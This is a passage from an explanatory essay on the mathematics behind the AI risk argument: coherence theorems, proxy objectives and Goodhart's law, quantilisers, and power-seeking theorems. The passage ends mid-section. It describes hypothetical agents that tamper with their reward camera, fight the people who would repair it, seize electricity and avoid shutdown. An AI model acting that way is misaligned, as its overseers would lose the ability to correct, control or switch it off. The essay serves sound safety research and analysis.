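|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before the offers start, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They would choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as they would without the contract. Suppose the contract lowers their chance of ending up with mushroom from 30% to 20%, raises their chance of pepperoni from 40% to 50%, and leaves anchovy at 30%. David's expected utility then rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the pair will keep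 finding such improvements until they share one complete ranking.

Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss, and that an agent can have gaps without using that rule. John and David turn down anchovy because they compare it only with the mushroom pizza they have. If they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, they could compare the whole sequence of trades with keeping the mushroom, and accept both trades. Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley responded by treating the first trade as a lottery. If there is a 60% chance of a later pepperoni offer, taking the anchovy is worth 2.4 to David and 2.2 to John, so both gain. If the chance is only 40%, it is worth 2.6 to David but 1.8 to John, who would rather keep the mushroom. The pair then have a real gap, and neither choice is dominated.

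Wentworth and Lorell's argument works in one important case, which they describe themselves. The two parties to the contract look ahead when they sign it but not when they trade. That would be strange in a single agent, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted system in advance. Thornley accepts that training might fill gaps in this way, but adds that some kinds of trade would have to come up more often than others during training. Suppose that half the time choosing A means missing a later offer of A-plus, and half the time choosing B means missing a later offer of B-plus. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses the better offer with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is, so a firm preference wouldn't help.

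Gaps in an agent's preferences may also be easily lost. An agent has little reason to resist someone who fills a gap, since it would then make only choices it already found acceptable. Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to design agents that let people switch them off, regards this as a serious limitation. So the coherence argument doesn't show that capable agents must have complete preferences, but they may not keep any gaps they start with.

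### Any behaviour maximises something

Another problem would remain even if every capable agent satisfied all four axioms. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, takes an arbitrary policy, meaning a rule that picks an action after any history of events, and builds a utility function for it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

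An agent following the policy gets the maximum utility at every step. A robot that only twitches is therefore an expected utility maximiser, and so is one that sits still. Even the customer who lost three pence can count as one, if they value having B at the first step, A at the second and C at the third, which is the sequence the trader sold them.

It follows that we can predict nothing from "this agent maximises expected utility" until we assume something about the utility function. Shah shows how little the theorem contributes to the case for danger by imagining a world without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything perfectly. Lotteries don't matter in that world, so the theorem requires little more than that the system's preferences be transitive. Yet a hostile superintelligence would be at least as dangerous there as in our world, so the danger must come from the content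 of the system's preferences rather than from the theorem.

The missing assumption is that the agent cares about outcomes, and not about the particular steps it takes to reach them. An agent that likes going in circles loses nothing it values to a money pump. The pi agent cares only about computing decimals, so a money pump does harm it, because going in circles uses electricity it could have used to compute more of them.

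Defenders of the coherence argument reply that it was always about agents that care about outcomes, and that training will produce such agents. Developers score systems on whether the code runs or the game is won, so a system that circles pointlessly gets a low score, and a utility function that rewards arbitrary sequences of actions is unlikely to survive training. This is a good argument, but it depends on how training works, and it is incomplete. As Levine notes, a system trained to get a high reward often doesn't adopt the reward as its goal, especially in situations unlike those it trained in. Shah's conclusion is also narrower than his title might suggest. He objects to presenting strong goal-directedness as a consequence of a theorem, but has since said that reinforcement learning probably will lead to strongly goal-directed systems.

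If utility may depend on every detail of history, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is empty, because any behaviour would fit it. If utility may depend only on the final state of the world, the claim leaves out many ordinary goals, such as keeping a promise or winning at chess without cheating, which concern part of what happens along the way. A useful version of the premise would describe something in between, such as an agent that cares about a few features of how events turn out and is flexible about how to bring them about.

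### Is coherence worth its cost?

Bales thinks the pressure on AI systems probably wouldn't make them immune to money pumps. Companies compete fiercely, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Rivals don't seem to bankrupt these companies by exploiting such cycles. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people notice more differences between their options and so have more ways to be inconsistent.

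Immunity to money pumps has limited benefits. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them, and can offer the right trades. Someone who wanted to exploit an agent could often do so more easily by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against any of these.

The drawbacks are more substantial. Effort spent on making preferences consistent could instead make the agent better at, say, finance. Choices that satisfy the axioms can also be hard to compute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that computing them is practical for some simple classes of utility function but not for many others. An agent with one of the harder functions has to approximate the best choice. The last drawback Bales gives applies to an AI system that designs its own successor. If the designer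 prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to exchange C for A, which the designer would regard as paying to make things worse.

The examples from companies and animals are suggestive at best. A cycle in a board's preferences may rarely come up, and a trader who could see one coming might well exploit it. The point about computation is stronger, but it counts only against perfect maximisers, not against very good approximations to them. Bales accepts this, and still expects optimisation to push AI systems towards maximising, especially in situations they meet often and where somebody is likely to exploit a mistake.

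Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a similar claim against Shah. Her title refers only to "a force", which might be real without being strong enough to win in every case. Elsewhere she raises a puzzle about where the force would come from. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, can trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without ever doing anything they object to. If their other values are connected in the same way, they are implicitly indifferent between almost everything. They then can't say that becoming more coherent would be an improvement, because by their own values becoming less coherent would be just as good. Similarly, the customer in the money pump lost three pence but also made three exchanges that they thought were improvements, and it is not obvious why they should act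 on the loss rather than the improvements.

Grace observes that people do seem to become more coherent over time, and asks for an explanation. For AI systems, a fairly simple explanation is that developers who track the losses caused by a system's inconsistencies will modify or discard it if the losses continue, whether or not the system has its own reasons to avoid them. This selection from outside is a firmer basis for the premise than Omohundro's picture of an agent that notices and repairs its own inconsistencies. However, developers will remove the losses that show up in their scores and may leave others.

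### What is left of the premise

The first step of the risk argument, as usually stated, is too strong, but a weaker version is well supported. If a system has preferences about outcomes, and developers select it for achieving those outcomes, its choices will tend to resemble an expected utility maximiser's in situations where mistakes are frequent and serious. The system may still have gaps in its preferences and be inconsistent where nobody has checked.

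This is enough for the risk argument, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can be dangerous too. We can represent such an agent by a set of utility functions. It prefers one plan to another when every function in the set gives the first plan higher expected utility, and it has a gap when the functions rank the two plans differently. Suppose a version of the pi agent has two utility functions. One counts only decimals, and the other also subtracts 20 units for blacking out the city. With the same plans and probabilities as before, the expected utilities are as follows.

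| Chance that operators stop the diversion | Utility function | Own data centre | Divert the city's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Decimals only | 90 | 105 |
| 30% | Decimals, minus 20 for a blackout | 90 | 85 |
| None | Decimals only | 90 | 150 |
| None | Decimals, minus 20 for a blackout | 90 | 130 |

As long as the operators have a 30% chance of stopping it, the agent has a gap between the two plans and may choose either. Once it is capable enough to rule out their intervention, both functions favour diverting the supply. The gap would then return only if the second function subtracted more than 60 units. The same penalty would deter an ordinary maximiser, but it provides less safety here because an agent with a gap may still divert the supply.

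## Why might a nearly right objective lead to very large harm?

The pi agent blacks out the city because its utility function leaves the city out. Its designers could add penalties for blackouts, water shortages, and many other harms, but the damage might not shrink with each addition. An objective missing only one thing people care about could still lead to very large harm.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. The things people value tend to compete for the same land, energy, money and time, so cutting an omitted variable can free up something the objective can use. When it does, the agent does better the further it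 cuts, until it reaches some limit. This doesn't happen to every omitted variable, because an agent has no reason to change one that doesn't compete with its objective, such as the colour of its data centre.

Russell's best-known example comes from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Thorstad quotes. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. The objective includes the time until a cure but not the health of the people in the trials. A weaker system with the same objective might have run an ordinary trial, because it could not run a larger one.

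Thorstad objects that language models don't receive their goals as hard-coded formulas, though developers still train them on scores that can leave out things people care about. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. He expects this uncertainty would also make them more likely to let people switch them off.

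### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A *proxy objective* is a measurable objective that stands in for what people want and can come apart from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's point into a theorem about proxies that leave something out. Their model makes five assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
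- Every attribute uses up limited resources, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the world reaches a stable state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

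Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes' values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement, and moves resources evenly from the omitted attributes to the included ones.

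| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps people at first, so someone who checked its results midway would be pleased. People's utility then falls below its starting level, while the proxy objective rises throughout.

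If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually take people's utility to or below any given level, however low. According to the main theorem, this is true for every incomplete proxy exactly when a mathematical condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns can be enough to ensure compactness. It holds if utility and cost are each a sum over attributes, the cost of a further unit never becomes negligible, and the utility gained per unit of cost falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

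The size of the loss depends heavily on the shape of people's utility function. Suppose nine units of resources are to be shared among three goods. People's utility is the sum of either the square roots or the natural logarithms of the three amounts, and the proxy is the same sum without the third term. People would do best with three units of each good, but the agent moves units from the third good and divides them between the other two.

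| Units of the omitted good | Units of each other good | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.00 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 4.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 4.495 | 4.34 | −1.60 |
| 0.001 | 4.4995 | 4.27 | −3.90 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.24 | falls without limit |

If people's utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of the three goods, moving from (3, 3, 3) to (4.5, 4.5, 0) lowers it by about 18%, measured from the utility of having none of the goods. If utility is the sum of the logarithms, the loss grows without limit as the omitted good approaches zero, and most of it comes from removing the last small amounts. Cutting the omitted good from 0.01 units to 0.001 raises the proxy by 0.002 and lowers people's utility by 2.3, but the agent makes the cut because its objective includes only the gain.

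The proxy includes two of the three goods in both cases, so the share of people's values that an objective covers is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. The harm depends on how much the omitted good matters when it is scarce, so omitting oxygen, which people need to live, is far worse than omitting variety in music.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth finds two problems with the theorem. First, it applies only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in reality a floor may stop the damage early. Second, it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when utility has a lower limit. The square-root example has such a limit. If people in it start with one unit of each good and the other six units are idle, the agent raises their utility from 3 to 4.24, even though its objective ignores a third of what they value.

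Neth proposes a different condition under which optimising a proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are today: some omitted good is above its minimum now, and every possible world with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. Someone who starts with three units of each good meets this condition, but someone who starts with one doesn't. I think it is a better basis for the risk argument than the original theorem, because it doesn't require infinite losses. It is plausible for goods such as food or breathable air. But it describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes to get there.

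Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. In the first, the machine keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its present level, so a suitable proxy can rise only if people's utility rises too. In the second, people keep replacing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from replacing the proxy. Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, and both remedies require them to keep track of what they can't measure. A superintelligent agent might also act too quickly for the second remedy to work.

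### Choosing the option with the best score

An objective that leaves nothing out can also fail if it scores options with some error. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

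Suppose every option is really worth 0, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 options will seem to be worth about 1.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2. Someone who picks it will be disappointed but no worse off than if they had chosen at random. If true values vary as much as the errors do, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of an option's apparent value is real. The best-looking of 1,000 options will then seem to be worth about 4.6 and really be worth about 2.3 on average, so searching more widely still leads to better choices.

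The outcome can be worse when the score and the goal are related in other ways. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, if a city rewards hospitals for the share of their patients who survive, that share may no longer be a good measure of their care. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

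- *Regressional.* The hospital with this year's best survival rate was probably lucky as well as good. This is the optimiser's curse.
- *Extremal.* A relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Better hospitals usually have higher survival rates, but a hospital where nobody ever dies may treat only sprained ankles.
- *Causal.* Changing the measure doesn't change the goal, because the measure was never a cause of it. A hospital could raise its recorded survival rate by correcting clerical errors, which would save nobody.
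- *Adversarial.* Someone with different aims exploits the measure, such as a manager who turns away the sickest patients.

In each case, a better survival rate doesn't by itself show that patients get better care.

### Rare but enormous errors

How well selection works depends on how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare under a bell curve. They are much more common under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Financial returns are an example.

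Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat each option's score as its true value plus an error. Suppose an agent chooses at random among options that score above some threshold, and that errors are independent of true values. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, raising the threshold eventually makes the expected true value of the chosen option fall back to the average of all the options, because almost every option with an extreme score has an extreme error and an ordinary true value. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and there is no upper limit on true values, raising the threshold increases the expected true value without limit.

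Kwa and colleagues' main result concerns a common way of training language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to reward the first. They also penalise the first model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the first model makes each answer than it originally did. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the original stays as close to zero as you like.

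Suppose the original model has a chance of 1 in t³ of producing an answer with a reward above t. A new model behaves identically 99% of the time and gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If the rare answers have rewards above a million, they need to occur only once in 100,000 answers to produce the same increase, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The penalty is then negligible, and people get almost the same answers as before despite the higher average reward. With a light tail, where the original chance is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

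Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models and found tails that looked light. When they searched for unusual text with very high rewards, the best example they found wasn't worth exploiting, because using it 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those models, but they are old, and the search couldn't cover every possible text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that training too hard on a reward model made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this can happen even with light tails if errors are not independent of true values.

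In the paper's example, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact except for mediocre options, those worth between −1 and 1, whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2. About one option in a thousand is a mediocre one that scores above 6 because of its error, while only one in a billion is really worth more than 6. Options chosen for scoring above a threshold are therefore worth little more than 1 on average, however high the threshold. The paper gives the limit as 0, but with these numbers it is 1, because the better mediocre options need smaller errors to reach the threshold.

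In these cases, hard selection wastes effort but doesn't make the outcome worse than no selection would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, selection harms the goal. The argument for catastrophe requires the strong form, or at least that the goal ends up much less well met than it is now.

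*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the assumption of independence and found an example of the strong form. There, the goal can't fall below 0 and has an average of 1, and large errors are most common when the goal is close to 0. With one choice of settings, options that score above 100 have an average goal value of only about 0.0001. Surprisingly, making the tail of the errors lighter makes the goal fall faster, so tails alone don't determine whether selection is safe. The paper also describes a benign case, in which the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. The score is then almost useless for telling which of the highest-scoring options are better, but raising the threshold still improves the goal.

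The strong case is a mathematical construction, so it doesn't show how often real errors behave this way. But competition for resources is a reason to expect this behavior in some settings. An agent that raises its score by taking resources from something the score omits will tend to score highest in the worst situations. The content system raised its score this way between the midpoint and the end.

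### Interfering with the reward

Some objectives exist only as a signal that people send to the agent. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of such a signal. They imagine a magic box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent learns from experience what produces reward and plans to get as much as it can.

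Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent can test these by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. Suppose it usually gets a reward of 0.6 a day, the maximum is 1, and it expects to run for another 1,000 days. If the camera hypothesis is right, it can gain about 400 units of extra reward. If the hypothesis is wrong, it loses at most one day's reward. Even if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, it expects to gain 4 units and lose about 0.6, so it runs the test.

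The agent then discovers that it can get the maximum reward every day as long as nobody removes the paper. Cohen and colleagues expect it to spend its remaining effort making sure nobody does. People might repair the camera, and they need energy that the agent could use to protect it, so an agent strong enough to win a conflict with them would have a reason to start one.

The argument assumes that the agent can think of the camera hypothesis, that it plans far ahead, and that nothing in its design strongly favours the box hypothesis. It also assumes that the agent gives up little reward by testing and can overcome people's resistance. The assumption about planning ahead is easy to change. An agent that cares only about today's reward has no reason to give any of it up for information about tomorrow. A deeper objection is that the agent may not be trying to get reward at all. As Levine noted,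 training with a reward often doesn't make the reward a system's goal. A system that came to value what the box measures would have no reason to cover the camera. Cohen and colleagues would answer that the training data can't distinguish the two goals. That is true, but it means training might produce either one.

### Goals that are easy to finish

The agent in this example keeps seeking resources even after it reaches the maximum reward. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips has the same problem. In *Superintelligence*, he adds that such an agent could build better instruments or guard against errors in its own reasoning.

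A small penalty for each recount would stop the checking quickly. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and every recount divides that chance by ten. If the penalty is one millionth of the value of success, the agent stops after four recounts, because a fifth would add less than a millionth to its chance of success. Without any penalty, it would go on recounting forever. But the problem of omitted variables remains, because the penalty has to cover everything the checking uses up. An agent penalized for the electricity it uses but not for the land its instruments occupy still has a reason to take the land.

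A limited goal gives an agent much less reason to gamble on taking control than an unlimited one. Suppose the paperclip maker is already 99.9% sure of success. If taking control would make it completely sure, but a failed attempt would ruin its chances, the attempt is justified only if it has at least a 99.9% chance of working. An agent that could double its expected number of decimals by taking control would need only a 50% chance. Bostrom's argument is therefore most worrying for an agent so capable that taking control would carry almost no risk.

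### Would it help to optimise less?

All these failures get worse as an agent searches harder for the highest score, so an obvious remedy is to limit how hard it searches. Neth considers a simple version, in which people run the system until they notice things getting worse, then switch it off and choose a better proxy. This would work well in the content example, where the best time to stop is midway. But people would have to notice the decline in time, and the effects of a bad plan may appear only once they are irreversible.

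Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising a proxy will fail, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The first claim supports caution, but it also implies that the limit is hard to set, because if we can't tell where a proxy will fail, we can't tell whether a particular limit is low enough.

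*Satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term, means accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficing pi agent might accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 85. Running on its own data centre, which is worth 90, would qualify, but so would diverting the city's electricity, which is worth 105. Bostrom points out that the rule does not favour the modest plan. Building a second agent that maximises the number of decimals might also be good enough, and might be the first plan the agent thinks of. Choosing at random among the acceptable plans gives the modest ones a chance, but this is the procedure that Kwa and colleagues studied, and it fails in the same way if the threshold is high and the errors are heavy-tailed.

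The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantiliser* starts from a base behaviour that people regard as fairly safe, such as the range of plans a person might try. It ranks these plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely each plan was under the base behaviour. If q is 0.01 and there are 10,000 equally likely plans, it picks one of the best 100.

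This makes the selected plans 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any kind of harm that we can measure as a non-negative cost:

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base behaviour

Suppose one plan in a million from the base behaviour would cause a disaster. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans are in the top 1% that the quantiliser chooses from, so its chance of disaster is a hundred times higher, or one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which plans are disastrous or what kind of disaster to look for. That is an advantage over adding penalties to an objective, because the bound also covers the variables the designers forgot.

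A quantiliser also limits behaviour that the KL penalty allows. In the heavy-tailed example, the new model gave answers with a reward above 1,000 in 1% of cases, compared with one in a billion for the original. These answers became ten million times as likely, but the divergence stayed small because it averages over all the answers. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make them at most a hundred times as likely.

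The guarantee limits harm only to the extent that the base behaviour is safe. Human plans may be fairly safe partly because few people carry them out, and they work slowly enough for others to object. The same plans might not be safe if a system carried them out perfectly and thousands of times at once. The system would also have to learn the base behaviour from examples, and could easily misjudge how often very rare plans occur.

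Risk also builds up over repeated choices. If a quantiliser makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with about 1% for the base behaviour. If a disaster takes three unusual steps and the agent quantilises each step separately, the full sequence can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this multiplication, but the agent must then commit to the plan before it knows how events will turn out.

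The most serious limitation of a quantiliser is that it can do only as well as the better plans in its base behaviour. Picking from the best 1% of human plans for curing cancer would probably not cure it. If only one plan in a billion would, the agent is unlikely to choose such a plan unless q is about one in a billion. At that q, the upper bound on a one-in-a-million risk is a billion times larger, or 1,000. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound no longer limits the risk.

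## Do power-seeking theorems show that most goals favour keeping options open?

The pi agent would benefit from more electricity and has a reason to stay switched on, but it is one agent with one goal. The third step of the risk argument extends this claim to most final goals. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to prove a similar claim in simple mathematical models, and people still rely on the results. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, cites some of them as grounds for treating power-seeking as more than a hypothesis about future superintelligences. Nobody in this debate disputes the proofs. But the proofs use "power" and "most" in technical senses, and much of the disagreement is about what follows when we keep to those senses.

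### A machine with four places to end up

Most of these theorems concern *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, though Tarsney uses decision trees. In a Markov decision process, the world is in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and that action. A *reward function* gives every state a number, which the agent receives for each step it spends there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

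The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience. Each step the agent waits for a reward multiplies the reward's value by γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If γ is 0.99, the same rewards add up to 100. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward after discounting.

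Suppose a machine can either stay on or shut down, which puts it permanently in a state called Off. If it stays on, it passes through a waiting state and then settles permanently into one of three jobs: calculating, sorting parcels or playing chess. Off also has a reward, which represents how well a world with the machine switched off satisfies the machine's goal. The rewards of the four final states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the machine is so patient that only the state it ends up in matters. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The machine must stay on to reach three of the four, so it stays on with probability 3/4. With 99 jobs instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

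### What "power" and "most" mean

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into general theorems. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front converts the total into a kind of average reward per step, since power would otherwise grow without limit as agents became more patient.

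If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. For a very patient machine, the waiting state has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (The probability of staying on is also 3/4, but that holds under any continuous distribution, while the power is 3/4 because of this particular one.) Power in this sense means having good options. It doesn't involve control over other people, and there are none in the example.

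Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same list of rewards to the states in a different order. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements support the claim as oppose it. Suppose the machine's four final states, Off and three jobs, have the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Six give the 10 to Off and the other 18 give it to one of the jobs, so 18 favour staying on and six favour switching off.

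Their two main theorems apply when one set of options contains a *copy* of another, meaning that we could relabel some states and find the whole second set inside the first. By the first theorem, if one state's options contain a copy of another's, it has at least as much power as the other state for most reward functions. By the second, if one action opens up a copy of the options that another opens up, it is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent can't reach the states involved by some other route.

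Both theorems hold for any discount rate, but they require the copy to match step by step, and few environments are so regular. The machine's choice doesn't qualify, because it reaches Off in one step and a job in two. If the machine cared only about the next step, it would compare Off with the waiting state, and each would have the higher reward half the time. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a further result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such an agent cares only about the state or cycle where it settles, and it tends to settle in the larger set. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, moving towards a ghost leads straight to "game over", while moving away keeps thousands of other endings within reach. For most ways of rewarding the game's states, including ones unrelated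 to its usual score, such an agent moves away.

An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice, even in this model. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move keeps three resting places available and another leads more directly to two of them. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to one with a power of 2/3. But the first move is optimal only a third of the time, because an agent whose favourite is either of the two places the second move leads to does better by taking that more direct route. Gallow's robot with the quart of milk was in a similar position.

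### Agents that don't optimise

Real systems rarely act optimally on complicated tasks. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on optimality. It simplifies Pac-Man to a game in which the player ends up with the ghost, a cherry or an apple, and survives with either fruit. The table gives the player's chance of surviving for each way of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, under three decision rules: maximising utility, minimising it, and picking at random among endings with a utility of at least 3.

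| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All three players survive two thirds of the time on average, even the one that wants the worst outcome it can get.

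For all of them, changing the utilities can change the choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from the first set, swapping some of those settings makes it choose from the second. If there are always n such swaps, and they all lead to different settings, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first. In the table, every assignment that sends the maximiser to the ghost has two partners that send it to a fruit. An agent that chooses the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

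This covers a wide range of agents, including some that are supposed to be safer than maximisers. It covers a quantiliser only if its base behaviour makes all outcomes equally likely. In Taylor's quantiliser, the base behaviour does not do this. If that base behaviour rarely includes resisting shutdown, the quantiliser will also resist rarely, at most 1/q times as often, however many ways of resisting there are.

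The theorem has little to do with wanting power, since it also covers an agent that picks one of the machine's four final states at random. That agent stays on 75% of the time only because three of the four states involve staying on.

Turner and Tadepalli think that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult adventure game. An early deep-learning method never found its way out of the first room, so no change to the rewards could get it to go anywhere else. A method that explores further can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room, or to stay for the key if the key is worth more. People want AI systems that they can direct to many tasks, so developers have a commercial reason to make them retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that such training will eventually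 produce agents that seek power over people, but they label this as speculation.

### Rewards and learned goals

Turner has since sharply criticised how people use the first set of theorems. In May 2023, Turner added a note to an earlier post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, when training a system with a reward often doesn't make that reward its goal. We may therefore learn little about a trained system from the optimal policy for its reward function. The note is more favourable to the work on retargetability, which can treat the reward function as an input to training and so can be used to study what kind of agent training produces.

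Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. The goal has to be compatible with training, meaning that the agent acted optimally for that goal in every state it visited during training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

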